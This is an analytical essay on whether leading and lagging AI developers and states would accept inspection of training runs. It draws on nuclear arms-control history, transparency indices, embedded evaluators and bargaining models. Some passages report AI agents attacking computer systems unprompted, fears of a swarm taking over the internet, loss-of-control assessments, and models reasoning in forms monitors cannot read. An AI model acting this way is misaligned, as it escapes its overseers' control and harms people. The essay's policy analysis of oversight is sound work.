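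In 2004 Brazil, a follower in uranium enrichment, quarreled with the International Atomic Energy Agency over keeping its centrifuge design secret. It was preparing to enrich uranium at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges its navy had developed. Brazil had far less capacity than the big European and Russian producers, but maintained that its design was original and efficient. It hid the centrifuges behind panels and would not let inspectors see them, although it was willing to let the agency track the uranium going in and out. Under a compromise reached late that year, inspectors could see more of the pipes and connections around the centrifuges, but the centrifuges themselves stayed covered.

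Some outside experts suspected that Brazil was hiding something less flattering, such as a design or parts from abroad. Either explanation suggests that followers can have a good deal to hide. If Brazil was telling the truth, it had a secret that the leaders lacked, and if the experts were right, its position was much like that of an AI developer with smuggled chips.

West Germany faced a similar choice in 1967, when governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe recount that West German officials expected the Soviet Union to use international inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry. The officials also saw a large benefit, because inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb and so give the Soviets less reason to attack. West Germany joined the treaty and accepted inspection, in effect trading some commercial secrecy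 for safety.

### Why the technology matters

Vaynman and Volpe use two features of a technology to explain why the nuclear industry has inspectors and the biotechnology industry does not. Who was ahead does not explain this difference. The first feature is how easily an outsider can distinguish the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When this is hard, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is integration, which means how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one weapon will see many other things. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 29 episodes, covering every weapon technology they could identify, into the four possible combinations of these features.

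| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that limit what inspectors can see, or do without them |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: close inspection, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953: almost no agreements, and none with effective verification |

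A technology can move between these groups, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them and wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well as military ones, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and pads for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. The Soviet Union had also caught up in numbers of missiles by then, which gave both sides more reason to agree but did not make the missiles easier to recognise.

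Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right of the table, which they call the "dead zone". This seems right for training runs if the treaty tries to ban military AI. The same chips can train civilian or military models, most of the work is identical, and a developer can adapt a finished civilian model to military use much faster than a shipyard can turn a freighter into a warship. AI is also highly integrated, since one data centre may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

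But a treaty could cap the size of training runs, or require developers to declare all large ones. Inspectors would then not have to judge the purpose of a run, just as the consultants of 1946 hoped to avoid judging the purpose of a nuclear plant. Large runs also need a lot of chips, power and cooling, which outsiders can partly observe. Daley therefore places large-scale computing between missiles and biotechnology. Under such a treaty, it would move towards the top right of the table, where states have agreed by restricting inspections to certain places, times or numbers.

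Choosing a rule that is easier to check helps only partly. Satellites may find a data centre, but they cannot tell one huge run from a thousand small ones, and a rule about training data or safety work depends on details that can't be seen from outside, which replay is meant to check. A size limit also becomes a poorer guide to danger as algorithms get more out of the same computing power. No rule makes AI less integrated, so inspectors would still work near secrets that the treaty doesn't cover. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they build, though they admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

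### Sorting the cases

The American retreat on inspection in 1987 and the refusal to open satellites to inspection fit the claim that leaders have more to lose. Acheson's committee also fits, since it carefully rationed American knowledge in 1946, as does the rejection of the biological weapons protocol if the commercial objections mattered. Khrushchev's resistance to test-ban inspectors and Brazil's panels at Resende are evidence against the claim. The failure of the Baruch Plan is not evidence either way, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and would probably have rejected any plan that denied him one.

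In the cases that fit best, one side was ahead and inspectors would have come close to its valuable secrets outside the agreement, such as a stealth aircraft or a vaccine process. Khrushchev's secret was also outside the agreement, although it was a secret about weakness. As with Saddam's palaces, what else inspectors might see mattered more than who was ahead. For an AI developer, being ahead and having secrets to protect from inspectors may go together, because the records used in a replay contain the leader's best methods.

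A handful of famous negotiations cannot show how being ahead or behind affects a state's attitude to inspection. They are famous partly because inspection was controversial, so they leave out the agreements in which nobody minded it. The United States was the leader in nearly all of them and was also the more open society, so it is impossible to tell how much of its behaviour came from being ahead. Some of the evidence about motives comes from memoirs written long afterwards. None of the inspections would have revealed anything as easy to copy as a training recipe. The 29 episodes that Vaynman and Volpe collected would make a fairer sample, but someone would first have to record which side was ahead and which side refused in each.

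## Which AI firms and states accept outside scrutiny now

No developer has submitted a frontier training run to replay inspection. Developers now accept weaker scrutiny when they publish facts about their models, let evaluators work in their offices, or sign on to rules that require them to report to a regulator. These arrangements still show who lets outsiders see sensitive material, and on what terms.

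In the public record of 2025 and 2026, leading AI developers are mostly no more closed than followers. If disclosure of any kind harmed leaders more than followers, leaders should be more closed on most measures.

### What developers publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored large AI developers on 100 indicators of openness about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the finished model. In the latest edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, December 2025), the average score was 41, down 17 points in a year, partly because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy.

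| Company | Model scored | Weights | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 |
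| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 |

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had an average transparency score of 41, the same as the whole field, while the two Chinese companies averaged 29. The paper suggests that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

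The three-point gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek means very little because their scores were based on evidence gathered in different ways. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that OpenAI and Google prepared reports on their own models, whereas the index team had to gather the evidence on DeepSeek and Alibaba itself. A company that writes its own report can disclose information it had never published.

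The total also combines facts that would help a rival train a model with facts that wouldn't. Stanford CRFM attributes the American companies' higher average to what they disclose about usage, effects after release and accountability, none of which would help a rival train a model. On basic facts about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI all scored zero, while DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored some points. So two of the three leaders published less than the Chinese followers on the subjects closest to a training recipe, as the argument about secrecy would predict, but several companies that were well behind published just as little.

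A company's business model seems to matter more than its position. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. On the part of the index that covers how developers build their models, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the others. IBM and AI21 also account for the higher average among open-weight developers. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones 35, but the three open-weight developers other than IBM and AI21 averaged 30.

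Changes over time show more clearly whether developers disclose less as they approach the frontier. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the mix of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, citing competition as well as safety. Mistral, a French company, lost 37 points on the index between 2024 and 2025. The index scored one of its open models in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, although Mistral had also stopped writing its own report.

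Meta became less transparent as it fell behind its competitors. Among the six companies scored in every edition of the transparency index, it dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. It published no technical report for Llama 4, a model that disappointed many users. Perhaps Meta disclosed less because it had less to boast about, like the drug companies that reported fewer trial results after a competitor's success.

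Chinese developers may also be becoming more secretive. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that they seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. That would be consistent with lagging developers starting to have secrets worth keeping. However, Anthropic competes with them, and the trend is far from complete. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, among the closest to the frontier, is an open model.

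A developer that releases its model's weights can no longer refuse some kinds of scrutiny. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. METR could download the DeepSeek models. Weights do not reveal how the developer trained them, however. A sealed replay would do nearly the reverse, examining the training while keeping the weights hidden.

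### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that METR carried out in February and March 2026, but no Chinese developer did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents working inside the four companies might start operating outside their developers' control.

The companies could redact what they had shared but could not veto the final text. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary and so a weak source, adds that any company could have left without METR disclosing that it had ever joined. If the summary is right, outsiders can't tell whether companies other than the four participants joined and then left, so the list of participants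 is poor evidence about who refuses.

Anthropic expanded outside access in the autumn. In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators who would check training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

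Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company won't publish some safety-relevant information, either because it might help malicious users or because it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The company instead shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

OpenAI followed on November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which study AI safety or the inner workings of models. Depending on the assessment, their staff may see checkpoints, source code and training data, which are most of what a replay machine would need. METR will sample checkpoints and study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards.

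OpenAI gave evaluators narrower access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Altman had matched Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but was glad that OpenAI had run the programme at all when nobody was forcing it to.

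Evaluators who read records that the developer gives them have to trust that the records are genuine, which replay would test. In other respects, they may learn more than a replay would reveal, because a person who has read the source code remembers some of it, while a sealed machine can return a verdict and nothing else.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because the findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also feared that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's published protocols include cooling-off periods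 and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

So both leaders have been willing to show code and training data to people who do not build competing models, while bargaining hard over who else could receive that knowledge. This fits a version of the argument in which the leader's loss depends on who inspects and whom they can tell, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders refuse all scrutiny. In the worked example, the leader accepted inspection once the chance of a leak fell below about 13 percent, and the risk with a well-chosen evaluator might be lower than that.

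Companies may also want to control publication to avoid embarrassment. Reuters notes that they may be heading for stock market listings worth a trillion dollars, and a bad safety report could lower the share price. The terms that Apollo Research obtained from OpenAI suggest that embarrassment isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Still, a person with experience of the labs told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A company could therefore cite a real secret as grounds for withholding an inconvenient fact.

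Leaders also disclose some information about their position without being asked. In late November OpenAI published figures showing how well its successive base models predict text, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". Competitors could use the figures to gauge how fast OpenAI was improving, but not to learn the methods it used.

### Rules that firms sign

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to document how they trained their models, including the data and computing power they used. They give regulators much of this information only on request, and not all of it is made public. Developers of the most capable models also report on the risks those models pose. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds any company that sells such models in Europe.

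The European Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

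| Company | METR's 2026 pilot | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Took part | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Took part | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Took part | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Took part | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Not a participant | Signed one chapter | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not participants | Not on the list | Not part of the accord |

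Mistral, a follower, told the public almost nothing, scoring 18, yet it signed the code and so agreed to document its models for a regulator. Followers, too, may care who receives the information. But the code added little to what European law already required, so Mistral conceded less by signing than it might seem.

In the White House accord on "super intelligence", six companies made voluntary promises to President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the promises cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to make them legally binding. Leaders and American followers all signed, so signing does little to distinguish them. A company could also keep a promise to have an independent audit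 in many ways, most of which would reveal less than replay.

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress write embedded evaluators into law. His outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun to follow some of them voluntarily. The proposal suggests that inspection is not the company's greatest fear.

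Others doubted the motive. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was shaping rules to its own advantage. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

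Sacks objected more specifically to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which safety rules would apply. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that this is about a hundred times less compute than the leading models use and that the rules would burden smaller developers, giving richer ones an edge. If training compute grows about threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a developer could be four years behind in compute and still be subject to the rules.

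The cost of hosting evaluators could deter followers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. A small developer would not have to pay for a whole new profession, but it might still refuse evaluators for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported Sacks's view that product liability lawsuits should discipline the industry, with no system of official approval. Liability would require less disclosure in advance, although a court could order a company to hand over training records after an accident.

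### What governments accept

China has supported international bodies for AI more readily than the United States has. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In November 2026, according to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

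The argument about secrecy predicts this pattern, in which a follower favours international oversight and a leader rejects it. But China's proposal concerned cooperation, standards and access to technology for poorer countries, not foreign inspection of Chinese training runs. China could support such an organisation while giving up almost no secrecy, much as the United States could once demand inspections that it knew Moscow would refuse.

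China's own secrecy rules are a better guide to what it would let an inspector see. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but still let foreigners use them through apps and websites. The draft exempted technology developers had already made public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

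The Chinese government evidently thinks that some of its companies' methods are worth keeping secret from foreigners. If the final rules treated a training record as restricted technology, a Chinese developer might need permission to show one to a foreign inspector. The exemption covers only work that is no longer secret. China also gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, so the rules are only partly meant to protect a commercial advantage.

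The United States and China have moved towards sharing reports of AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline for them. A warning that a system has malfunctioned might embarrass the country that sends it and could reveal roughly what its models can do, but it needn't explain how a developer trained them. Governments can agree to this limited exchange without settling whether they would tolerate inspectors.

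Some of the strongest American arguments against a general halt come from people who support inspection at home. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic argued in May that safety talks would go best if the United States first built a large advantage, and that acting against chip smuggling and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

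A lead of that size could make the United States less willing to accept replay. If a leak cut the follower's lag by between a third and a half, the rough proportion from the Soviet atomic project, it would save the follower 4 to 12 months. At a 20 percent chance of a leak, with each month of lead worth 10 units, the leader's expected loss would be 8 to 24 units, compared with a loss of 6 in the original example and a benefit of 4. A month may be worth less to a country with a long lead, but the leader would accept replay only if a month were worth less than 5 units when a leak saved 4 months, or less than 1.7 units when it saved 12. Anthropic's plan might therefore strengthen American negotiators' position but make them less interested in a deal that included replay.

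China would probably see the offer differently as well. An agreement offered only after China's supply of chips had shrunk would resemble the Baruch Plan, which required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium before the United States gave up its bombs.

### Motives other than secrecy

Leaders have several reasons to welcome evaluators that could outweigh whatever they lose in secrecy, and one is fear. Amodei wrote that he was convinced to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Someone who believes this should value verified restraint at far more than the worked example's 4 units. Anthropic gave evaluators wider access soon afterwards, which is the order one would expect if a developer weighs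 danger against secrecy.

Anthropic may also benefit from a reputation for openness. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join, and that those companies often then became interested in the same practices. He calls this a race to the top and thinks it works best for the leading company. Outside evaluators may therefore help a leader attract staff and customers, and it could benefit overall even if a few of its secrets leaked.

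A leader might also support compulsory evaluation because it wants to bind its rivals. In the worked example, the leader refused inspection because it stood to lose 2 units, or a fifth of a month of lead. A law that slowed its competitors by more than about six days would offset that loss. Leaders that support compulsory evaluation may therefore still stand to lose a lot from inspection, but expect the law to set their rivals back more. The same leaders might reject an agreement that bound them without slowing anyone else.

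Signing the European code may not show that a company welcomes scrutiny, since the company may only be choosing the easiest way to meet a legal duty it already has. Chinese firms' absence from the White House accord and METR's pilot can't count as refusal, because the accord was an arrangement with American companies and there is no public sign that METR offered DeepSeek or Alibaba a place.

The argument can account for any case of openness by supposing that the leader trusts the inspector, so it needs a prediction that could fail. METR may provide a test, because it now has people inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI, and each company is the other's closest rival. If fear that inspectors will pass on secrets drives the companies' decisions, both should narrow METR's access to training methods or insist on separate teams, but place no such limits on evaluators with only one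 client. If they treat all their evaluators alike, the inspector's identity matters less than the Reuters account suggests.

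## Reciprocal inspection and payment for unequal losses

A government that asks to inspect a rival's training runs usually has to open its own. Under reciprocity, both sides accept the same number of segments, the same kind of machine and the same limits on what may leave the machine. Equal access can still lead to unequal losses. If only one side knows how to halve the compute needed for training, only that side can lose that secret.

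Reciprocity also has an effect that the worked example left out, which is that each side may learn something from the other. A leak that costs the leader three months of its lead gives those months to the follower. With the same invented figures as before, the totals are:

| | Verified restraint | Own secrets leaking | Other side's secrets leaking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | +4 | −6 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
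| Follower | +4 | −0.6 | +6 | +9.4 |

The leader does slightly better than the −2 it had before, but it still refuses. The follower's gain rises from 3.4 to 9.4.

Together they gain 8, because one side's loss from a leak is the other's gain and both still get the assurance they wanted. Any payment from the follower to the leader between 1.4 and 9.4 therefore makes both better off than no deal. A payment of 5.4 would exactly offset the expected leaks and leave each side with 4. Since a month of lead is worth 10 units, the acceptable payments range from about four days of lead to about 28.

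### When no payment is enough

This bargain works only if everything the leader loses goes to someone who can compensate it. Suppose a leaked method also reaches developers in other countries, who start to catch up with both the leader and the follower, and as a result the leader loses another 5 units and the follower another 4. The leader's net falls to −6.4 and the follower's to +5.4, so even if the follower handed over its entire gain, the leader would be 1 unit short. The other countries benefit, but they aren't parties to the agreement and can't be made to compensate the leader.

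In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider the related problem of one state deliberately giving another its knowledge of AI. The giver would want proof that the receiver won't pass the knowledge on, use it for forbidden purposes or let it be stolen, which means controls on the receiver's staff and computers. Such controls would be harder to arrange after a leak, since a follower that had learned something it shouldn't know would be unlikely to volunteer to have inspectors guard it.

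A bargain can also fail because the leader values its lead much more than the follower values catching up. On balance the leader expects to give up 0.54 months (0.6 from its own leaks, minus 0.06 from the follower's). If a month is worth *V*ₗ to the leader and *V*f to the follower, their joint gain is

8 − 0.54 × (*V*ₗ − *V*f).

With *V*f at 10, this is positive only while *V*ₗ is below about 24.8. A leader might value a month that highly if it expected to build superintelligence soon, because it could then lose the race by losing a month, while a follower that gained a month might still lose.

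The last difficulty is that the follower may not pay. The leader can't take back a leaked method, and a follower that has learned it gains nothing by keeping its promise. If the follower promised 9.4, the leader would have to believe it had at least a 15 percent chance of receiving it to agree. The true chance may be close to zero if the two states expect no further dealings.

Payment in advance moves the risk to the follower, because the leader could take the money and then turn the inspectors away. Small instalments before each round of inspections would limit what either side could gain by cheating. They would also give the follower a reason to continue, since it would want the next round. If the follower narrowed the gap in the meantime, the leader would need less compensation. Once a leak would save the follower 2.3 months rather than 3, the leader would accept inspection without payment.

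### What a follower could pay with

The most direct way for the follower to compensate the leader is to give up training time. If the follower switched off its training chips for a week before the first inspection, it would lose about 2.3 units, leaving the leader at +0.9 and the follower at +7.1. The equipment used to check compliance with the agreement could probably also confirm that the chips were idle. A permanent limit on the follower's compute would be worth more to the leader, but it would be harder to persuade Beijing to accept one because it would look much like American export controls.

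Compensation could also take the form of market access or supplies. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists industries in which China leads the United States, including batteries, rare earths, transformers and power plants. American data centres need some of these, so guaranteed supplies might make up for losing several days of the American lead in AI. But the companies that benefited might not be the ones whose methods leaked. The US government would have to pass some of the compensation on to the AI developers or expect them to lobby against the agreement.

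The follower could also offer wider restraint, such as more safety research. In Gan's game, the two countries can sustain a pause until month 18.9. If both also commit to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it, the pause can last until month 25.5. The added commitment still lengthens the pause unless the extra checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. Paying in safety research costs the follower less than an equally valuable gift of cash would, because the research reduces a danger to both sides.

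Sometimes the leader may have to pay the follower. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of the control in an unrestrained race, instead of half, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat. Gan finds that the pause then lasts only until month 10.8. Gan doesn't consider payments between the countries, but adding a payment of 0.06 units to the follower to the same equations, made only if both comply, extends the pause to about month 15. The payment equalises the two countries' gains before monitoring, which are otherwise 1.56 and 1.44.

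How much a follower would pay also depends on whether it thinks it is losing. The critique doubts that China, a confident and rising power, would accept so invasive a deal because of an eight-month lag. A co-writer of the scenario replied that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the party in front, but conceded that China would have much less reason to want one if it caught up. If the follower valued verified restraint at only 0.5 and expected to learn no more than it gave away, it would gain 0.5 from inspection and refuse to pay the 1.4 that the leader needs.

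### Trading technology for restraint

Under Stafford and Trager's "IAEA solution", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the leader deliberately shares knowledge with the follower. In return, the follower stops trying to build the most dangerous technology. The transfer of knowledge that is a loss in the replay argument is here the leader's side of the exchange.

In the model, two states choose in each period whether to do research. Research may produce a useful discovery, or an accident that harms both states, and at some unknown point a discovery will prove decisive. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts research, the race resumes permanently.

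In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, this works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three ahead would rather keep everything. When they made losing the race less damaging, no gap worked, because the leader had too little to fear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap. It puts the American lead at about seven months, though nobody knows how many discoveries that is.

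Stafford and Trager also consider having the leader pay the follower in cash, which works in some cases. In others, the leader gets so far ahead while the follower sits out that the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower foresees this and plans to start racing just before the payments stop. The leader foresees that in turn, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this because the follower never falls too far behind to resume the race. They find that such a deal can sometimes hold even if one side can't observe the other's research, though their paper is a preliminary draft and many of these results come from computed examples.

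A leak from replay is a poor substitute for this kind of sharing. In the model, the leader chooses what to share and shares things it has already tested, while a leak might expose its newest method. The follower would also get the leaked information whether or not it had held back.

Their historical case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suggests another arrangement. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of weapons technology. Countries without bombs objected to a permanent division between those that had them and those that didn't, and they won articles promising help with civilian nuclear power. Whether this help slowed the spread of weapons is disputed, and some studies found that countries receiving it were more likely to seek a bomb.

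The treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors; the nuclear powers gave technology instead. If an AI agreement allowed replay only of the follower's runs, the leader in the worked example would gain 4.6 and the follower would lose 0.6, so the leader could pay the follower to accept. Their joint gain would be 4 instead of 8, because the follower would get no assurance about the leader. But the leader wouldn't have to expose its methods to inspectors or rely on a promise of payment.

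### Choosing the inspector

Harack and colleagues expect the inspecting state to prefer direct inspection, which gives it more reliable information, and the inspected state to prefer a domestic agency as an intermediary, which can protect its most valuable secrets. An international body could then judge whether each country had written the agreed standards into law, as happens in civil aviation and shipping. Alternatively, states could send expert teams to assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering.

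The table extends the worked example to three inspectors. Its leak probabilities and assurance values are invented, on the assumption that a more distant inspector leaks less to the rival but also convinces it less.

| Inspector | Chance of a leak | Value of assurance to each side | Leader's net | Follower's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival state | 20% | 4 | −1.4 | +9.4 |
| A joint secretariat | 10% | 3.5 | +0.8 | +6.2 |
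| Each side's own government | 2% | 0.5 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

With these numbers, a joint secretariat makes payment unnecessary. The two sides together gain slightly less than they would with rival inspectors and a payment, but neither has to rely on a promise of compensation. A developer's secrets are safest with its own government, but a rival has little reason to believe a government that vouches for its own companies. A secretariat with staff from many countries might also leak to states outside the agreement, and no payment from the follower would cover that loss.

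Harack and colleagues suggest putting the checking machines in a neutral country. Both sides would control who and what went in or out. Because a physical attack on the building could expose secrets, each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines' memory. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, although some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

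Human inspectors are harder to secure than machines because no one can wipe their memories. If automated checks couldn't settle a dispute, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors look at selected material and report only a single bit, compliant or not, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Afterwards, the assessors might be barred from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which the researchers consider unworkable in most situations.

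METR's work shows that even mild secrecy is inconvenient. According to Planned Obsolescence, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the material behind its risk report for several months. One employee who tested a company's defences from the inside had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with a manager for three weeks. METR also had to explain in advance how each question related to the risk of AI escaping control, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A leading developer may find such an inspector easy to accept partly because the inspector learns so little.

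### Opening the research to everyone

The AI Futures Project, whose plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, compared four levels of openness.

Under **total research transparency**, almost all code, methods and experiments at the frontier would be public. Model weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay inside the data centres. The project would also limit the data leaving them to roughly a megabyte a second. At that rate, copying out a current trillion-parameter model would take only 12 days, so the cap would offer little protection without the public log of all outgoing data that the plan also requires.

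**Filtered transparency** would keep research inside a guarded site, with American and Chinese auditors present. Researchers could leave the site, and so could reports that both governments had approved. Most leaks would probably come from researchers remembering methods after they left. **Algorithmic security** would prevent those leaks by making researchers and auditors live on the site without outside contact. The fourth proposal, **shutting it all down**, would ban AI research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors could enforce the ban by counting chips and visiting buildings, without seeing any algorithms.

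The project gave very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each proposal, and said its staff are not security experts. The last two columns apply those guesses to the worked example, where the leader's secrets are worth three months to the follower.

| Proposal | Algorithmic progress leaked | Months the leader gives away | Leader's net without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
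| Total research transparency | 67% | 2.0 | −14.1 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1.4 | −8.7 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Shut it all down | No new methods to leak | – | – |

The project nevertheless recommends the first. Its main argument is that outsiders who could see the research would help governments make better rules. It also argues that openness would remove much of the reward for racing, because a company that must publish a new method at once gains little by finding it first.

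Its example is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which lets people monitor what a model is doing. A company might gain an edge from a model that reasons in a form people can't read, so each company has a reason to develop one before its competitors do. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was trying, and would know that any advantage from trying first would quickly disappear. With confidential audits, it would still have a reason to try and to persuade the auditors that the result was safe. (According to Planned Obsolescence, the four companies in METR's pilot all said that they didn't use such designs.)

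If this is right, the table overstates the leader's loss, because openness would make a month of lead worth less. But the value of a month would have to fall from 10 units to about 2.2 before the leader accepted total transparency without payment. That seems unlikely while compute remains scarce, since a company with more chips can still profit from a method everyone knows. Planned Obsolescence predicts that the United States would lose much of its lead under the plan, and describes a more limited system of outside audits as the more likely result.

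Published methods would also help secret projects, which could use the world's research and contribute nothing. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because it worries more about bad regulation. It would also steer companies towards making progress through larger training runs, which would leave fewer new methods to leak.

Sharing the research only between the two governments might not solve the problem either. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter proposed restricting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance and permanently stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could break the agreement by running it in secret.

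Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China with access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, which are the things Washington is least likely to concede. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman concludes that verification can't create a bargain when one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. That is true of verification alone, but a payment could change the division if both governments were willing to discuss one.

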